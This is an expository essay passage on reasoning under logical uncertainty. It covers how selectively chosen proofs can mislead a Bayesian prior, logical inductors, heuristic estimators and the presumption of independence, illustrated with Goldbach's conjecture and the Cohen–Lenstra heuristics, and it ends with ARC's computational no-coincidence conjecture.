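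The chances of drawing each sentence add up to 1, so a troll can do only limited damage. This also makes the probabilities converge. For any sentence x, we can choose a finite set of sentences so large that the process will almost certainly draw x or not-x before it draws any unsettled sentence outside the set. A finite set has only finitely many logical relations within it, so after some day the proofs reveal no new ones. From then on, new theorems barely change the probability of x.

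The agent's limiting probabilities depend on which theorems it eventually sees, not on their order. If it eventually sees every theorem of PA, these probabilities are coherent over PA, and the universal claim about prg gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1. At every stage, a program can compute the agent's probabilities to any desired accuracy, because it can calculate how many draws make x or not-x almost certain to appear.

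The bounds protect few sentences well. Fewer than 100 sentences can have a chance above 1% of being drawn, because the chances would otherwise add up to more than 1. For every other sentence, the bounds do not stop a troll from driving the probability down to 1% or lower. There are infinitely many sentences of the form "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", and their bounds weaken as n grows, although nothing makes input 1,000,000 more doubtful than input 10. The probability of every sentence still converges, so a troll can cause only finitely many large swings in each, but that may not help an agent that has to act on its beliefs during a swing.

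I think the prior's inability to learn patterns is a more serious weakness. The prior treats proofs as draws from a fixed distribution, whatever their real source. After seeing a thousand theorems chosen to discredit x, the agent still expects the next one to come from that same distribution. This protects it from trolls, but it also means that a million proofs of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" don't make the next instance more probable unless some proved theorem connects them. The agent also expects to eventually see a proof of either the universal claim or its negation, although PA proves neither.

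### Attempts to add learning

One way to learn patterns is to draw random programs that list sentences, instead of drawing the sentences themselves. Demski explains in *A problem with the modified Demski prior* why this seems to fail even for a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands on "true" 30% of the time. Programs that predict every flip lose weight by a factor of about 2^0.88 per flip on average, because each prediction could have been wrong. After 1,000 flips, they have lost a factor of about 2^881.

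A program that makes no predictions about the first 1,000 flips loses no weight for them. It only has to be slightly longer, perhaps by a few dozen bits, to specify where to start. Programs that have only just started to predict therefore outweigh those that have learned from the earlier flips. Demski calls the argument a sketch because he did not rule out that programs with an intermediate strategy might make the method work.

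Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) builds on Eisenstat's prior. It adds a growing pool of random programs that each accept or reject lists of sentences within a time limit. A program leaves the pool if it runs out of time, rejects the theorems proved so far, or rejects both a sentence and its negation as the next entry. When the remaining programs disagree about the next entry, the process picks a side at random, with probability proportional to that side's weight, and removes the programs on the other side. An agent could use this to learn, for example, that everything a certain program outputs is true.

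Appel then found a problem with a rule that an agent would want to learn. The rule rejects any list that contains x, some other sentences, and a statement that those sentences imply not-x. But a list can reach a point where the rule forbids both x and not-x, and the rule then leaves the pool. The agent therefore becomes nearly certain that even a rule that has always held will eventually stop applying.

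### How the proofs were selected

Eisenstat's prior makes a crude assumption about where proofs come from. A more careful agent would ask why it is seeing these theorems and not others. The same question arises with ordinary evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* imagines a clever arguer who is paid to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer cannot lie, but can leave out anything that would hurt the sale.

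*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives an example of how much selection can matter. A coin is biased towards either heads or tails, and each heads doubles the odds of a bias towards heads while each tails halves them. After ten flips, a reporter mentions three heads. If the reporter would have mentioned those three flips whatever their results, the odds of a bias towards heads are 8:1. If the reporter mentions all the heads and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 1:16.

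The trick with the digits of π would fail if the agent knew how the troll selected the theorems. Suppose the agent knows that the troll computes a digit and always says "If prg outputs only 0, 1 or 2, then this digit is", followed by the correct parity. The agent then expects to hear "odd" with probability 1/2 whether the universal claim is true or false. When it hears "odd", it learns that the digit is odd, but the odds it assigns to the claim don't change.

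But an agent rarely knows how a speaker chooses what to say, and has to learn it. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) shows that a computable Bayesian agent cannot do this in general. He imagines a listener that considers every set of sentences a program can list, and gives nonzero probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is reciting that set. The listener also believes that the speaker is honest, so it gives any sentence probability 1 given that the speaker says it.

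Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of PA in some simple order. The hypothesis that the speaker does this predicts every statement correctly, so its probability can rise above 1/2. The listener is then more than 50% sure, for each theorem, that the speaker will eventually say it. Because the listener trusts the speaker, it must already give each theorem a probability above 1/2 and each refutable sentence a probability below 1/2, which no program can do.

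The difficulty comes from the rule that a Bayesian agent that believes a hypothesis must immediately believe everything it implies, including theorems the speaker will not reach for a million years, and not from any trouble predicting what the speaker will say next. A reader questioned whether this had much to do with selected evidence, since the problem arises for any honest speaker whose future statements the listener can describe. Demski agreed that researchers would do better to see the theorem as a limit on how much anyone can improve Eisenstat's prior, which avoids the problem by including only one hypothesis about where the theorems come from.

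*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023) responds with an everyday case. News sources belong to two camps, and anyone persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other's unreliable. The order of reports can affect what people believe if they decide whom to trust as they go along. But this seems a different problem from trolling, because a Bayesian who kept track of every possibility would reach the same beliefs after reading the same reports in any order.

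### Changing beliefs without Bayes's theorem

Logical inductors avoid trolling because they don't have to condition on each theorem. When the deductive process proves "x implies y", the inductor sets new prices that traders cannot exploit, and it doesn't have to halve the odds of x.

The price of x must still converge, because if a troll could push it down and up forever, the trader who buys one share low and sells it high would exploit the agent. The trader doesn't need to know which theorems have been proved or why the price is moving, so the argument works for any deductive process, whatever order it proves theorems in.

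The agent's prices converge even if the troll is a program that reads them every day before choosing the next theorems. The troll and the agent together form a program that lists theorems, so the troll's choices count as a deductive process as long as every theorem eventually appears. The troll may cause many swings at first, since the criterion doesn't bound their number in advance. Different orders of proof may also lead to different limits, whereas the limit of Eisenstat's prior depends only on the set of theorems.

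If an agent gives up Bayes's theorem, its probability for x after a proof of y may differ from its probability for x conditional on y before the proof. An agent that could foresee this difference might want to stop its later self from changing its mind in that way. Demski's early work on this problem used Bayesian updates on proofs because he wanted agents to endorse their own future changes of belief.

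He later concluded that this kind of endorsement requires less than he had thought. Suppose that if an agent learned what probability its later self would give x, it would adopt that probability now. The agent then has no reason to interfere with its later self, even if it cannot predict what its later self will believe. This condition forces the agent to follow Bayes's theorem only if it knows exactly how it will respond to each proof. An agent with limited time usually doesn't know this, because working out what a new theorem implies may take more computation than it can do beforehand. Logical inductors approximately satisfy the condition, since they learn to trust their own later prices.

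## Estimating the expected number of counterexamples

A logical inductor needs many settled outputs before it can rely on a pattern, and its definition does not specify how long that takes. An agent that reads a program's code can sometimes avoid this wait by estimating the probability that the program misbehaves on each input. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of bad outputs, and calculating it requires neither a proof nor a long history of predictions.

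### Adding up the chances of failure

Suppose a program fails on input n with a chance of 1/n². For example, a program would fail at most this often if it output 3 only when a certain block of digits of π, twice as long as n itself, consisted entirely of 7s. The expected number of failures beyond N is then

1/(N+1)² + 1/(N+2)² + 1/(N+3)² + …,

which is about 1/N. An agent that has checked every input up to a million without finding a failure should expect about a millionth of a failure among all the rest.

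If the block of digits is only as long as n, the chance of failure is of the order of 1/n, and the sum 1/(N+1) + 1/(N+2) + … has no finite limit. If the chance is exactly 1/n and the inputs are independent, the agent should expect a failure eventually, however many inputs it has checked. For example, a program that has passed its first million inputs has a 1/2 chance of passing every input up to two million, and a 1/1,000 chance of passing every input up to a billion.

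Only the second conclusion requires the inputs to be independent. The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures, so the figure of one in a million holds even if failures cluster. Without independence, though, an infinite expected number does not guarantee a failure. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 determined every outcome, with input n failing whenever the number was below 1/n. The expected number of failures among inputs beyond a million would still be infinite, but the chance of any failure among them would be about one in a million.

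### The presumption of independence

The chance of failure on a single input often depends on several conditions whose joint probability nobody can calculate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes how mathematicians estimate such probabilities. If they can estimate the chances of A and of B but know nothing about how A and B are related, they multiply the two chances to estimate the chance of both. They revise the estimate if they notice a relation. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule in much the same form in 2012.

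They illustrate it with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases, so there should be infinitely many pairs.

The same calculation wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The calculation underestimates the number of twin primes, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for this, with smaller corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate by about 30%.

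The probability from such a calculation accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will find a relation that overturns the calculation. For example, the rule wrongly gave a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime.

Wikipedia lists 105 unsolved problems in number theory. After looking at a sample, Christiano and colleagues estimate that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they also judged which arguments were convincing.

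### Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, was still open in early December 2026. It is a universal claim because, given any such even number, a program can search for the two primes.

An even number N splits into two parts in about N/2 ways. If each part has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, independently of the other, about N/(2(ln N)²) of these splits consist of two primes. But the parts of an even number are either both even or both odd. Discarding the even pairs leaves half as many splits, but each odd part is twice as likely to be prime, so each remaining split is four times as likely to consist of two primes. The estimate therefore doubles to N/(ln N)². If the splits are also independent of each other, the chance that none consists of two primes is about e to the power −N/(ln N)².

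| Even number | Estimated prime pairs | Actual prime pairs | Estimated chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 6 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 21 | 28 | 8 in 10 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 5,239 | 5,402 | about 10^−2,275 |

Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi reported in 2014 that they had checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18. A number of that size should have about 2 × 10^15 pairs of primes that add up to it. If we add up the chances of having no such pair for all larger even numbers, the expected number of counterexamples has hundreds of trillions of zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Even numbers with no small odd prime factors have about a third fewer pairs than this estimate, but allowing for that still leaves hundreds of trillions of zeros.

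We should be less sure of the conjecture than this figure suggests. The uncorrected calculation gives the same answer for odd numbers, where it is badly wrong. If two primes add up to an odd number, one of them must be 2, the only even prime. So 11 is not a sum of two primes, because 9 is not prime. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the reason is much more likely to be an undiscovered relation of this sort among large even numbers than chance.

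*GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, in which every even number above 2 is a sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Alexander Mangerel had proved this in 2024 for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Goldbach's conjecture implies the weaker version, so the proof is evidence for the conjecture in Pólya's sense, but only very slight evidence, because a counterexample to the weaker version was already unlikely. About half of all numbers have an odd number of prime factors, so an even number N should have about N/8 suitable pairs, or about 125 when N is 1,000.

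### Two predictions about powers

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fourth power is never the sum of three positive fourth powers. There are roughly d³ ways to choose three numbers below d, and the sums of their fourth powers spread over a range of about d⁴, so the chance that one of them equals d⁴ is roughly proportional to 1/d. These chances have an infinite sum. The presumption of independence therefore predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

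95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

The equation a³ + b³ = c³ leads to a sum of the same form. Christiano and colleagues calculate that the equation should have about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many altogether. A search of that range finds none, which should happen about 5% of the time if the estimate is right. The equation has no solutions in positive whole numbers, so the search result was not bad luck.

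The calculation fails because the cases are closely related. A formula turns any solution into a much larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none of any size. Noticing this changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues consider the cubic equation unusual and think that predictions of a few scattered solutions are usually correct.

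### Class groups as random objects

Assuming independence is one way to treat a fixed mathematical object as random. The Cohen–Lenstra heuristics use a richer model and have recently had a striking success.

A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we add √−5 to the whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Adding the square root of a negative number leads to an imaginary quadratic field. Each such field has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The class group is a finite collection of elements with a rule for combining them.

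In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra proposed that these groups behave as if drawn at random, with groups that have more symmetries being less likely. They left out the part of the group connected with the prime 2, where Carl Friedrich Gauss had already found structure that a random model would miss. For any odd prime ℓ, the model predicts that a group has, on average, exactly 2 elements whose ℓth power is the identity, including the identity itself.

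Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971. In December 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved it for ℓ = 5 with a computer-checked proof, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Until then, nobody could prove even that the average for ℓ = 5 had an upper limit, although the random model had given its exact value 42 years before the proof.

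Unlike the universal claim about prg, this prediction concerns an average, so no single field could refute it. It supports the broader idea that a fixed object behaves like a random one once we remove its known structure.

### What a heuristic estimator does

Mathematicians use experience to decide when a random model applies and which corrections it needs. Christiano and colleagues want a program that could do this, which they call a heuristic estimator. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a statement, or a formula for a number, together with a set of arguments. It always returns a best guess, using a default if it has no arguments.

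They work out by hand how such a guess should change, using the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ with b no larger than a. In the first row of the table, they assume that a sum of two fourth powers equals another fourth power only by chance.

| Newly noticed fact | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| A solution with a common factor comes from a smaller solution | 1.4% |
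| Sums and single powers both cluster at the lower end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The smallest a that could have given a solution by this calculation is 6. The only fourth power in the right range is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105, which is not a fourth power. Checking every a up to about 2,000 lowers the chance of a solution to about 0.01%. Fermat proved that there are no solutions.

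Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- For any proof that a quantity is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
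- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of X times Y is the product of their estimates.

They know of no estimator that has all six properties, and finding one is an open problem. They do not show that the properties contradict each other, but simple attempts to satisfy some of them violate others. One simple estimator returns the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing more can be proved about them. This estimator gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2, although exactly one combination is correct. A more sophisticated estimator accounts for the correlations found in the arguments and treats everything else as independent. It sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a square, which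 is provably never negative.

Christiano and colleagues give up a seventh property, that every valid argument should improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, so that the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first number is 1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof makes the guess worse. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator, much as a troll misleads a Bayesian agent. Ignoring the order of the arguments does not prevent this, because that person can still leave some out.

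A later paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

When a claim holds even though the expected number of counterexamples is large, mathematicians look for the reason. Gowers expressed this as a general principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

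In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by Eric Neyman, restated the idea as a precise conjecture about circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of simple operations on bits, and it is reversible if no two inputs give the same output. Neyman considers reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the claim that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

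Suppose a circuit has 30 bits, so n = 10. Then 2^20 inputs, a little over a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1/1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of counterexamples is 1,024, and the chance of having none is about 10^−445. Yet some circuits clearly have none, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

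The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that a single fast program can recognise all such reasons. The program receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and accepts or rejects in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. For every circuit without counterexamples, some advice of polynomial length must make the program accept. It must also reject 99% of random circuits, whatever the advice.

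The remaining 1% allows the program to accept some circuits that have counterexamples. If it had to reject every such circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n. Whether an input is a counterexample then depends only on its middle n bits. These have 2^n possible settings, each with a 1/2^n chance of giving counterexamples, so the expected number of bad settings is 1, and the chance of having none is about 37%. Many circuits of this type therefore have no counterexamples just by chance, so the program has to accept the whole type.

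An earlier version of the conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. Neyman dropped it partly because a program could succeed by testing a few random inputs, without analyzing the circuit. In the final version, the counterexamples can be too rare for sampling to find.

Whether a coincidence is outrageous also depends on how many others one might have noticed. Hilton, in a comment on the conjecture, suggests counting the bits needed to describe the coincidence. Ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, we should expect about ten to occur, and these need no explanation.

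No proof or refutation of the conjecture was known in 2026. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the circuits without counterexamples had very obvious structure. A 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. The Alignment Research Center's more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the center's researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how structure explains a surprising behaviour.

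The center works on AI safety and wants to explain why trained neural networks behave as they do. Neyman writes that a refutation could weaken the center's belief that such explanations exist.

### How the evidence differs from a logical inductor's

*Mike's-Eye View* illustrates the difference between reasoning from structure and reasoning from samples. In its example, a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score of all numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. If 1,000 checked numbers all score −1, someone who reasons from samples will estimate an average near −1. Someone who assumes that the scores are independent, with an average of 0, will change only the 1,000 checked terms and estimate about −0.000001.

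The second answer looks absurd after such a run, and a sensible person would doubt the presumption of independence. But the *Mike's-Eye View* suggests that if independence fails, some argument about the structure of the numbers will explain why, and the estimator can take that argument into account.

A logical inductor learns from samples in a broad sense, since its traders profit from whatever has predicted well. Christiano and colleagues point out that the argument from independence alone would not raise the inductor's probability for the twin prime conjecture. The inductor would give weight to such arguments only after they had made many successful predictions. By contrast, the presumption of independence gives an estimate immediately, even for a program that nobody has ever run.

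Logical induction has stronger guarantees than heuristic estimation. Its theorems hold for every efficiently computable pattern, while no theorem supports a heuristic estimate, which can move from 1 to 0 when someone notices a formula. Christiano and colleagues hope for a property they call soundness, meaning that arguments can never permanently drive the probability of a true statement to 0. They also expect a good estimator to keep the probability of a true k-bit sentence from falling far below 2^(−k). This resembles the Occam bounds for logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues proved, but soundness may be impossible to prove for any interesting estimator.

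When the chance of failure at input n is 1/n², the doubt left after checking N inputs shrinks to 0 as N grows, as the Gaifman condition requires. The sum of these chances covers only ordinary numbers, whereas nonstandard numbers keep a logical inductor permanently unsure of an independent claim. Christiano and colleagues use a self-referential sentence to show that this approach cannot work for all of arithmetic, because no estimator can keep certainty possible for every true statement.

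### Why a small expected count does not settle provability

The expected number of counterexamples gives no information about whether a proof exists. Let f be a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 with no apparent pattern, and consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of its first N outputs are 1s. If the outputs behave like coin tosses, the expected number of failures is less than 10^−28. Yet a proof would have to use some structure in f, and f may have none. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such unprovable truths are everywhere, and that mathematicians rarely meet them because they choose subjects with enough structure for proofs. They also expect that most of these truths can't be proved unprovable.

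Neyman thinks the no-coincidence conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC. A proof would have to rule out circuits that have no counterexamples purely by chance, and he expects that to be impossible, however unlikely such circuits are.

A bad output from prg requires a PA proof of 0 = 1, so the unpredictability of π is irrelevant. The simplest count gives each possible proof some independent chance of reaching a contradiction. Because there are infinitely many possible proofs, this wrongly implies that one of them almost certainly does. Christiano and colleagues discuss this problem for ZFC and think a reasonable estimator would probably treat any set of axioms as inconsistent until it found something in their structure that explained why they might be consistent.

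The usual explanation for PA is that its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, but an agent that reasons only from PA cannot turn this into a proof.

Christiano and colleagues also consider an estimator that trusts itself, meaning that learning that a convincing argument exists has the same effect on its estimates as seeing the argument. Since PA proves that every instance of the claim about prg is provable, such an estimator might assign every instance a probability close to 1, and so accept the universal claim. PA itself cannot make this inference. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, prevents a consistent proof system from trusting itself in general, but it does not obviously apply to estimates that remain open to revision. Christiano and colleagues call this idea speculative, because nobody can test a self-trust rule without an estimator to add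 it to.
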